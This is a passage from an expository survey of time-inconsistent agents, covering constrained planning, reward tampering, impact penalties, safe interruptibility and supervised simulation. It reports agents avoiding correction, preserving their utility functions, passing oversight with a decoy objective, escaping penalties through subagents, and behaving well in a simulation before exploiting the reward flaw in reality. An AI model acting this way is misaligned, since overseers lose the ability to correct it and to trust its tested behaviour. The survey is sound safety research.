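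Chong and colleagues prove, under standard sufficient conditions for optimality, that the original policy is optimal at every state it reaches if the agent uses the residual cap for that state. The exchange argument from the baseline proof still applies, because any continuation that meets the residual cap at y gives a complete policy that meets the original cap.

The agent can still exceed the cap when two continuations are equally rewarding. Suppose an episode has two equally likely branches and the optimal policy has a frequency of 0.1 in each, under a cap of 0.125. Each branch contributes 0.05 to the overall frequency, so the residual cap in the other is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.15. If each branch also offers an equally rewarding continuation with a frequency of 0.15, the agent may switch to it in both, because both calculations count the same unused allowance. The overall frequency then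 rises to 0.15. The designer can prevent this by dividing the spare allowance between the branches in advance.

A designer could also replace the cap with a fixed penalty for each bad state. Chong and colleagues show that, with the right penalty, the original policy satisfies Bellman's equation at every state it reaches. In Haviv's example, any penalty above 200 works. At 300, a is worth 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5 per step and b is worth 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −10, so the agent prefers a both at the start and at y. The penalty turns the problem into ordinary utility maximisation, so the baseline proof applies.

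The charge is hard to find. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) point out in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* that it depends on both the starting state and the level of the cap. An agent that keeps the old charge when it solves the problem from a later state is not guaranteed to meet the same cap from there. The designer must also calculate the charge from a model of the whole episode, and if that model is wrong, the agent may cause too much harm even though its choices are stable.

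### Branches that can no longer happen

The residual cap at y depends on chain 1, which the agent now knows it will never enter. Chong and colleagues take their objection to this from the optimisation researcher Alexander Shapiro, who argues that an optimal decision should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. This is close to Hammond's view that only the rest of the tree matters. Chong and colleagues call the concern legitimate and give a second example, "squander or save", in which the residual cap becomes far too loose.

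Someone buys a lottery ticket that wins with a small probability ε. A loser then decides whether to buy a yacht, and a winner decides whether to squander the money. The cap says that the expected frequency of being broke must not exceed 0.3. For losers, the frequency is 0.4 with the yacht and 0.2 without it. Since almost everyone loses, the optimal policy skips the yacht after a loss, which leaves 0.1 of the cap unused. All of that unused allowance goes to the winner, whose residual cap is

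(0.3 − 0.2(1 − ε)) / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε

If the chance of winning is 1%, the residual cap is 10.2. No frequency can exceed 1, so the winner faces no limit, and the optimal policy is to squander everything. The cap is so high because calculating it involves dividing by the small chance of winning. Dividing by a small probability is also what earlier allowed a near-optimal policy to ignore a rare shutdown request.

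Here, re-planning with the original cap makes the agent more careful. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) uses a version in which squandering after a win leads to certain bankruptcy and saving carries a 0.05 risk of it. A winner who re-solves with a cap of 0.3 has to save. So re-planning under a fixed cap isn't always less safe. The original cap is too loose at the current state if episodes that miss that state average more harm than the cap, and stricter than the certified policy requires if they average less.

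Whether the agent should answer for other branches depends on what the cap is for. Suppose a city can tolerate a certain total amount of harm from a thousand identical machines. Machines in chain 1 use up part of that total, even though they had no choice, so the others must cause less harm, and the residual cap is the right one. But if the cap sets how carefully each machine should act in its own situation, Shapiro's objection is sound, and a machine should not be allowed to act recklessly because it was lucky in the lottery.

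### What the three agents do

A naive agent plans to take a, reaches y, re-solves the problem from there with the original cap, and takes b. A resolute agent takes a because that was its plan. A sophisticated agent foresees at the start that it would take b at y, so the only plan it would carry out breaks the cap. No earlier choice lets it avoid y, so it has no permissible plan unless it can refuse to start.

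An agent that re-solves with the residual cap also takes a, and it doesn't need to be resolute. It only has to store the number 0.05 and treat it as its limit. Such an agent is much easier to build than one that acts against its current preferences, provided the designer can calculate the limit correctly.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the sophisticated agent has more options. A rover explores a cave with two tunnels, and its expected wheel damage must not exceed 5. If it heads for tunnel A, it is equally likely to see signs of rock or of clear ground. Continuing through A causes expected damage of 8 if it sees signs of rock and 2 if it sees signs of clear ground. The average is 5, so the plan "take A whatever you see" meets the cap, and it earns a reward of 12. Choosing tunnel B at the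 outset also causes damage of 5 but earns only 10.

A rover that re-solves with a cap of 5 after seeing signs of rock will switch from A to B. In simulations, a rover that followed its first plan earned 12.00, and one that re-planned at every step earned 6.12. A rover restricted to plans that stay under the cap after every observation chose B at the outset and earned 10.00. One would expect these results of a resolute, a naive and a sophisticated agent, respectively. The naive rover does worst because it loses reward by heading towards A and then gives up the larger reward that justified the trip.

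The resolute rover earns the most, but in about half of its runs it drives into a tunnel that it believes will cost 8, although a lower-cost route is open. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It is consistent with the certificate, which covers only the average over both observations.

They also tested re-planning on five other problems. Re-planning reduced the share of runs that overspent their budget in five of the six problems, but eliminated overspending only in the small cave example. It also lowered the reward in five of the six. In a task where a rover collects rock samples, overspending rose from 51% to 78% of runs and the reward fell from 10.43 to 1.68. The re-planner updated its remaining budget at every step, so tracking past spending was not enough to keep every run within budget.

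### Limits on every run

Haviv's remedy was a *sample-path constraint*, which requires the long-run frequency of bad states to stay under the cap with probability one, not just on average. A policy then meets the cap at the start if and only if it meets the cap at every state it can reach. This stops the lottery winner from squandering. But no policy satisfies the constraint in Haviv's example, because half of all episodes end up in chain 1, where the frequency is 0.2, above the cap, whatever the agent does.

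Chong and colleagues respond that a constraint should cover only what the agent controls. They would apply the limit to chains 2 and 3 but not to chain 1. The agent then plans from the start to take b, and still prefers b at y. This makes the agent consistent, but the original guarantee no longer holds because the overall frequency is now 0.15.

Ho and colleagues propose a limit that is stricter than a cap on the average but looser than a cap on the worst case. At every history the agent can reach, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original cap. A run can still cost more than expected because the agent was unsure of its situation, but the agent can't plan to exceed the cap after bad news and rely on luckier runs to bring the average down. They prove that the resulting optimal policies satisfy Bellman's principle and never need to randomise. In their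 benchmarks, these policies never exceeded the cap, though they sometimes earned much less reward. In the largest rock-sampling task, the reward was 6.61, compared with 10.78 for a policy that met the cap only on average.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

All these repairs give the agent information that the physical state leaves out. Carpentier and colleagues add the current level of the constraint to the state and let the agent choose how that level will change after each possible event, as long as the changes average zero. In Haviv's example, the level starts at 0.125, rises by 0.075 if the agent enters chain 1, and falls by 0.075 to the residual cap of 0.05 if it reaches y. Carpentier and colleagues prove that when the random events are independent and have finitely many outcomes, dynamic programming on the larger state gives a policy that remains optimal from every later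 combination of state and level.

Chow and Pavone use the same device, which they call "risk-to-go", for a wider class of risk limits. Their lottery example contains an error. They report that, with a 10% chance of winning, the optimal plan is to save after either a win or a loss, with a value of 12. But squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives an expected bankruptcy risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the cap of 0.3, and a value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. So under the time-consistent solution, the agent still squanders after a win. Adding the risk-to-go level to the state makes the agent follow the original plan, including the part that looks unreasonable.

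When the limit applies to every run rather than only on average, an agent can track a simpler quantity, the budget minus the costs incurred so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that an optimal policy then needs only the state and this remaining budget, and *Sauté RL* (2022) builds a training method on the same idea.

This simple account fails when the cap is on the average. Suppose the budget is 5, and the agent takes a gamble that costs 10 or nothing with equal probability. If the gamble costs nothing, the agent still has 5 left and may gamble again. That raises its expected cost for the whole episode to 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, even if it spends nothing more after losing the first gamble. The cap after a win should have been (5 − 0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 0, because the 50% chance of losing 10 already used the whole budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and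 Kumar, 2026) likewise reports that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces an average cap in deterministic settings but not in random ones, where the paper's method tracks a different quantity.

Another approach is to check each action as the agent takes it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, sets a limit for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, tightens that limit in dense or changing traffic, and replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds it. In four simulated driving tasks, this cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The filter doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action, so re-planning can't bypass it. But it needs accurate cost estimates and a safe enough alternative at every step. It also prevents the agent from accepting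 one high-cost step in exchange for many low-cost ones, which the original problem allowed.

### Risk measures built step by step

A limit on the average can hold even if a few episodes are disastrous, so a designer may prefer to cap a measure of risk. Many such measures are themselves time-inconsistent. Chow and Pavone give an example with variance. An agent first loses 0 or 10 with equal probability, and then normally loses another 10. Its total loss is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the cap on variance is below 25, the optimal policy is to lose 20 in the second step after losing nothing in the first, so that the total is always 20. But an agent that re-plans after losing nothing in the first step has no reason to lose the extra 10, so it breaks the cap.

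In problems like this, foresight alone leaves an agent worse off than commitment would. In *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) compare an investor who commits to the best initial plan with a sophisticated investor, who plans around their own later re-optimization. Both want a high average return and a low variance. Judged at the start, the sophisticated investor does strictly worse whenever there is more than one period. In their example, the gap after N periods is 1.04ᴺ − 1 − 0.04N, or about 0.08 after 10 periods and 4.1 after 50. If the state is the whole probability distribution of wealth instead of just current wealth, backward induction recovers the committed investor's plan.

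The other approach is to change the risk measure. A risk measure is time-consistent if it meets Cohen and Elliott's monotonicity condition, with "at least as safe" in place of "at least as good". *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, every such measure has a recursive form. With Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ as the costs of three steps and ρ₀ and ρ₁ as one-step risk measures, it is

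Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂))

The agent can therefore plan by backward induction.

This excludes some natural safety requirements. Average Value-at-Risk, for example, is the average loss in the worst 5% (or some other share) of episodes. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that it can't be broken down into steps of this kind. Among the standard "coherent" risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of different total losses, only the expectation and the worst case can be. A designer can apply Average Value-at-Risk afresh at each step, but this limits a tail average of tail averages rather than the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that such nested values can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, which makes them hard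 to interpret.

A recursive measure does not solve Haviv's problem either. Expected frequency already has the recursive form, and the agent at y still exceeds the cap when it re-plans. Chow and Pavone stress that a constrained problem can be inconsistent even when its objective and constraint both use time-consistent measures. To be consistent, the agent also has to carry the right threshold forward.

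Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, any policy that no other policy uniformly beats can be made time-consistent by constructing suitable risk measures for the later stages. A claim of time consistency therefore means little until the designer states which criterion the agent will use later. For example, a lottery winner who squanders everything is time-consistent if the later criterion is a residual cap of 10.2.

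## Agents whose objective is replaced during the episode

A user can change an agent's objective partway through an episode by correcting its reward function. The plan that was best before the correction is then usually no longer best, and an agent that expects the correction may try to prevent it.

### Scoring the future by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can affect the program that computes their rewards. This program, called the *implemented* reward function, may differ from the *intended* one, which rewards what the user wants. The user can correct the implemented function during the episode. An agent tampers with its reward function if it interferes with the program or with the feedback that updates it.

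A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the total reward it will receive, so the function in place at each future step scores the state at that step. Write Sₜ for the state at step t, Θₜ for the reward function at step t, and m for the last step. At step k, the agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

It can raise this total by making the later functions more generous. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed having the agent use the function it holds now to score every future state:

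R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

In what Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent at step k scores outcomes by Θₖ, the reward function in place at that step. A more generous function at step k + 1 adds nothing to the total at step k, and the agent can't change Θₖ because it was in place before the agent acted. But at step k + 1 the agent starts scoring by Θₖ₊₁. If the user has changed the function in the meantime, the agent's utility function has changed too, and the baseline proof no longer applies.

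The formula doesn't specify how the agent should expect to act later. The agent can predict that each later step will follow whatever function is in place at that point, or it can plan as if its current function will control every step. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

### Rocks and diamonds

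They compare the agents in a small grid, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward per step for each item in that area, one for rocks and the other for diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but at the start rocks count +1 and diamonds −1. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a particular square. The user's square is next to the agent's starting point, and walking around it takes two extra moves.

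The standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. It doesn't have to avoid the user, because it can switch the reward for rocks back on afterwards.

The problem is easier to analyze for the other two agents as two steps, choosing a route and then collecting something. Suppose the initial function assigns 2 to the rocks in total, −1 to the diamond, and −0.2 to the detour around the user.

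| Route | Value if the agent goes on to collect rocks | Value given what it will really collect |
|---|---|---|
| Past the user | 2 | −1 (the diamond) |
| Around the user | 1.8 | 1.8 (the rocks) |

The considering agent uses the right-hand column. It predicts that after a correction it would collect the diamond, which its current function scores at −1, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks for the rest of the episode. The ignoring agent uses the middle column and takes the shorter route. The user corrects its function, and the agent then replans and collects the diamond, as the user intended.

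The ignoring agent reaches the user because she happens to stand on the shortest route to the rocks, not because it seeks correction. If she stood in a far corner, it would have no reason to visit her and would go on collecting rocks.

### Why foresight leads to resistance

The considering agent is a sophisticated chooser. Its algorithm uses backward induction over every reward function it might hold at each later step. Everitt and colleagues draw it as several agents, one per step, each with its own objective. Lattimore and Hutter also use game theory to study agents whose discounting changes over time, and prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows about the change.

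The ignoring agent is a naive chooser, because it doesn't foresee that a new function will change its plan.

Foresight kept the sophisticated agent in the drug example from becoming an addict, and the considering agent avoids the user for the same reason. A correction, like an addiction, leads the agent to act later in ways that score badly under its initial function. Backward induction treats a correction by the user the same way as damage from a software fault, since both make the agent pursue a different goal in later steps.

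A resolute agent would serve the user no better. It would take the short route past her, receive the correction, and collect the rocks anyway because that was its plan. It has no motive to avoid the correction because the correction doesn't change what it does. Of the three types, only the naive agent collects the diamond, and only because it re-plans. The safety property here belongs to the re-planning procedure, not to any policy the agent chose at the start, so making this agent stick to its first policy would remove the property.

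Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems will be driven to protect their utility functions from modification. Elsewhere he gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the agent considering how a new goal would affect its later actions. An ignoring agent doesn't consider this, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

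Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already turned Omohundro's argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so using the bug is optimal, and winning then no longer affects its score. A "realistic" agent, which corresponds to the considering agent, keeps its utility function because changing it would make its future self play worse chess.

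Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its actions remain optimal by its original utility function, whatever policies it later adopts. This is an all-optimal guarantee, meaning that it holds however the agent breaks ties. An earlier result in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) is weaker because it assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, and so leaves its utility function alone whenever there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues argue that safety requires proving that things cannot go wrong, rather than that they can go right.

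Ties are a serious problem for the ignoring agent, which the 2016 paper calls "ignorant". If two policies behave alike except that one also installs a different policy for the next step, the ignorant agent values them equally, because it assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions regardless. Leaving itself intact and wrecking itself can therefore both be optimal, so "does not damage its own goals" is only a some-optimal guarantee. If one of the number-flipping squares lay on the shortest route to the rocks, the agent would walk over it as readily as it walks past the user.

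### What the proofs assume

Everitt and colleagues derive two claims from three assumptions. The first is that a considering agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. More exactly, the agent wants every policy that is optimal under the later function to be optimal under the current one too, so it wouldn't mind if the user doubled all its rewards. The second is that an ignoring agent has no reason to influence the function at all.

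- *The reward function is private.* It affects the world only through the agent's actions. Both claims need this. It fails if other people can see the function and respond to it, because the agent may then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.
- *The reward function is uninformative about transitions.* Reading it doesn't help the agent predict what its actions will do. Only the claim about considering agents needs this. Suppose the user knows which of two tunnels has collapsed, and would respond to a tampered function differently depending on which one it is. A considering agent could tamper with the function just to see her response. An ignoring agent plans as though it will never see the later functions, so it expects to learn nothing from them.
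- *Rewards depend only on states.* The score for a step depends on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is in place by then. Both claims need this. If the rocks-and-diamonds function also paid a bonus of 0.5 for still counting rocks as +1 at the end, the ignoring agent would accept the 0.2 detour to avoid correction.

Privacy looks like the hardest of these to secure, because overseers have good reasons to inspect an agent's objective and act on what they find. Suppose the overseer stops any agent whose function rewards rocks. An ignoring agent could install a function that rewards diamonds to pass the inspection, planning to collect rocks afterwards. At the next step, however, it would score its options by the new function and collect diamonds. The deception would correct the agent, but only because this overseer tests for the right thing. With a weaker test, the agent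 could install any function that passed.

Everitt and colleagues say that the assumptions often won't hold completely, and suggest judging case by case how much the failures matter. They also note that the assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal diagram.

An agent's objective can change even if nobody edits its reward function. Hibbard proposed computing rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, so that it gains nothing by fooling its sensors. Such a reward function depends on how the agent stores those beliefs. If the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, one predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model as (0.1, 0.9). The unchanged reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour. A considering agent therefore has a reason to prevent its predictive model from being retrained,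 or to make sure its reward function changes to match. An ignoring agent has no reason to do either, provided the predictive model is private too.

### Protection from accidents or openness to correction

According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it. The considering agent is the better design if the initial function is correct, because it will avoid anything that might corrupt that function, but it will also preserve any errors the function started with.

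An agent's tendency to preserve its objective affects more than a user's one-off corrections. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an agent learns its values by gradually revising its utility function, a realistic version will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected reward.

The ignoring agent is simpler to program because it needs no backward induction and no forecast of later reward functions. However, it maximises the result of following its present reward function to the end, which won't happen, and Everitt and colleagues note that this may restrict how designers can train it. Orseau and Armstrong used the same idea to build learners that people can safely interrupt.

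The ignoring agent also prepares badly for correction because it doesn't expect it. It may spend many steps moving rocks into the goal area, then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. It might crush a diamond to save one move, even when a correction is likely and would make the diamond valuable. A considering agent has the information needed to keep its options open, but it has no incentive to do so until its function changes.

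Indifference to correction also falls short of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, because a corrigible agent preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. An ignoring agent wouldn't destroy the user's transmitter to escape correction, but if the transmitter were in its way, it would destroy it to reach the rocks a step sooner.

A further difficulty arises when the reward function describes a person's preferences and the agent can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that scoring the whole future by someone's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence that person. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that uses this scoring pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates each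 further step at −10. His preferences change as a side effect of getting what he first asked for, without the assistant trying to change them.

Updating the function as the person changes can reinforce the change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them he would want to see them all the time. An ignoring agent that plans by Bob's present preferences never shows them to him while he is in his natural state. But if some outside event turns him into a believer, the agent adopts his new preferences and keeps him a believer by showing him conspiracy theories from then on. An agent that still used his original preferences would not show them, and he would recover. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and each either leaves room for undesirable influence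 or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

So the ignoring agent's openness to correction is only as good as the process that supplies the corrections. That is acceptable in rocks and diamonds, where the user knows what she wants and the agent can't change her mind.

### A penalty that starts again at each step

An *impact penalty* reduces an agent's reward when its actions have large side effects. One version, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn some other reward, chosen by the designer. The designer also chooses the baseline for measuring this change. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at this one step.

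The comparison therefore restarts at every step from the current state. One advantage is that an agent that has put out a fire has no reason to relight it. It might relight the fire if the designer instead compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted and the house had burned down.

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Stuart Armstrong argues that this penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, by which he means it would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, which it gets no reward for pressing. With discount factor γ, being able to reach the red button in n steps is worth γⁿ, so moving from n squares away to n − 1 incurs a penalty of γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ.

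The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps, during which the robot goes from 7 squares away from the red button to 3 and back to 7. Most of the terms in the sum cancel, leaving a penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷). A 46-step detour takes the robot as far as 30 squares away and back, for a penalty of 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰). But the robot has to move south to reach the red button, so suppose it can also bar itself from moving south. If the ban lasts long enough, the robot incurs a single penalty of about γ⁷ for losing access to the red button. It can then take the direct route with no further penalty, because walking past the red button no longer makes the button easier to reach.

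With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 10 for the blue button, the totals are:

| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1.678 | 0.605 | 1.073 |
| Long detour | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Ban on moving south, then direct route | 1.678 | 0.210 | 1.468 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.395 for the ban, even though it never planned to go south and walks the same 8 steps with or without it. The ban has this value because the penalty depends on what the robot *could* do. Unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied up to prevent something he would otherwise have done, the robot loses only actions it would never have taken.

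Armstrong traces the problem to the penalty's definition, which depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it. Removing an action changes that best value and so changes the penalty. If the penalty depended only on the current and previous states, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the robot would gain nothing by restricting itself. Armstrong rejected the explanation that the problem comes from the baseline moving at every step, because the same trick works with a baseline fixed at the start. In that case, the robot gains by making sure it can't reach the red button in fewer than 7 turns.

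Rohin Shah replied that attainable utility preservation does produce an ordinary reward function, and that agents maximising such functions are normally time-consistent. He thinks the inconsistency appears because Armstrong placed the ban outside the model of the environment. If the designer adds a variable to the state that records whether the robot can move south, the penalty becomes a reward function that depends on this variable. The robot is then moving to a state with a better score rather than restricting its future self. Armstrong made much the same point in a follow-up, and concluded that maximising a reward function isn't enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

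Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so it matters little which is correct. The more important problem, as Shah restates it, is that the penalty rewards the robot for having fewer actions available, which nobody intended. The robot could be proved time-consistent in the enlarged model and would still reduce its penalty by two-thirds without changing its route. One reply to Armstrong's post adds that such self-restriction can be good if the agent gains a narrow ability in place of general power. Whether it is good depends on what the agent gives up, which the size of the penalty doesn't measure.

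### Handing the work to a subagent

Resetting the baseline also creates a more direct loophole, which Armstrong describes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The agent builds a second machine, a *subagent*, that pursues the same reward, and from then on the agent does nothing. Its action at every later step is the same as the baseline action, so in a deterministic world the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The agent is penalized only for building the subagent.

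These penalties can also be zero. Armstrong's agent builds a subagent and programs it to wait for two turns. If the agent heads for the red button in that time, the subagent doesn't interfere. Otherwise, the subagent can then act without restriction. The penalty measures how well the agent could reach the red button if it tried. Since the subagent wouldn't interfere with an attempt, building it doesn't change the measured ability. The agent never tries, so the subagent is unrestricted after two turns.

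Haviv's agent made a similar mistake at y when it left the harm in chain 1 out of its calculation. The impact penalty doesn't count the effects of actions the agent has already taken.

A reply to the post argues that a stepwise baseline was never meant to be used alone. Designers can add *inaction rollouts*, which compare the outcome if the agent acts and then does nothing for several steps with the outcome if it does nothing throughout. A rollout that begins when the agent switches the subagent on includes the subagent's later actions. Designers can also choose auxiliary rewards that almost any active subagent would affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

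Armstrong accepts that rollouts have some effect, but thinks they change what the penalty limits. The original penalty limited what the agent was *able* to do. With rollouts, the subagent only has to avoid *doing* the penalised things. For instance, it can't press the red button, but it can acquire the power to press it at any time. He adds that building a subagent must be penalised more than the other useful things the agent could do, and that the subagent can be programmed to keep its measured effects very small.

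Another repair is to measure facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities, and compare them with what would have happened if nobody had switched the agent on. Armstrong shows that a subagent then makes no difference, because the penalty counts a change in the world whichever machine caused it. With the stepwise baseline, the same measure fails as completely as the others. The repair also brings back the problem of the agent relighting the fire, unless the designer rewards it only for as long as the fire stays out.

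## Learning agents that can be interrupted

A supervisor can also take over an agent's actions for a while without changing its objective. An agent that learns from experience will also learn from the interrupted episodes, and may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If each job counts as one decision, going out earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although nobody meant to change its priorities. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

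### Acting as if no interruption will come

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in the world. Their model has a rule that signals when an interruption should start, a probability θ that the signal takes effect, and a substitute policy that chooses the agent's actions during the interruption. A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for the task without interruptions. Such a learner ends up acting as if it will never be interrupted again, even if it has been interrupted many times.

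The probability θ has to start below 1, because an agent that is always stopped in some situation can never learn what its other options there are worth. It can approach 1, but only slowly. In one of the proofs, θ at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so at the millionth step a signal still has about a 7% chance of having no effect.

A small example from Orseau and Armstrong shows how a safely interruptible agent gives up reward. The discount factor is 0.5. In one room, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to a second room. There it can earn another 1, but a supervisor may force it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving on is best, with a discounted total of 2. If the supervisor intervenes on at least half of the agent's visits, that policy is worth less than 1.75, while staying in the first room forever is worth 1.8. The policy that earns the most then stays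 in the first room, where the supervisor can't intervene, but a safely interruptible agent still goes into the second room and so earns less.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table that estimates, for every state s and action a, the total discounted reward Q(s, a) from taking a in s. After each step, they move the entry for the last action towards a *target*, which is the reward r the agent just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. They differ in how they calculate that value.

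- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In the second room, the forced action earns 0. Q-learning lowers its value estimate for that action, but its target for entering the room uses only the highest estimate there, so entering keeps its value of 2. Sarsa's target uses the estimate for the action actually taken next, so the forced actions lower the value of entering until the agent prefers to stay in the first room.

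Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The result holds only in the limit, so interruptions can still distort the agent's choices during learning. A variant called *Safe Sarsa* fixes Sarsa by computing the learning target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced on the agent.

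### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to other kinds of interference. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function that gives the probability of each action being executed, given the agent's policy and current state. They call the agent's own policy *virtual* and the resulting behaviour *empirical*. The function can represent a broken motor, and because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting the agent proceed.

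An agent can avoid interference by steering towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by hiding or disabling an off switch, or by adjusting its present action or how its policy looks so that it doesn't trigger the interference. Whether it has an incentive to do either depends on what the learning algorithm optimizes. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that are equivalent when nobody modifies the agent's actions.

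- *Reward maximization* looks for the policy with the highest total reward in practice. It makes no assumption about later actions, because it only compares whole policies by their results. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and keep the successful ones, work this way. The agent has both incentives.
- *Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. Interference doesn't appear in the equations at all, so the agent has neither incentive.
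- *Virtual policy value* assumes that the agent's own policy will choose every later action. The algorithm for it, Virtual Sarsa, works like Safe Sarsa, and again the agent has neither incentive.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the later actions that are really executed, as ordinary Sarsa does. The agent takes future interference into account but ignores interference with its present action, so it has an incentive to steer away from the supervisor but not to disguise its policy.

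Empirical policy value may have no solution. In an example from Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor replaces action 3 with a bad action only if the policy always chooses action 3. If the policy sometimes chooses another action, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 and the next best action is worth 2, so the agent should always choose action 3. But if it always does, action 3 is worth −0.8. The value of an action depends on the policy that contains it, as it does with the overseer who decides whether to deploy an agent.

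### A supervisor who runs a simulation first

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

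Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, which lasted 10 million steps each. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Goes to | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
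| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| *Intended behaviour* | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour because of how they broke ties, then learned behaviour that got less reward. The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of treacherous turn, in which an agent cooperates until the supervisor trusts it with higher stakes. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

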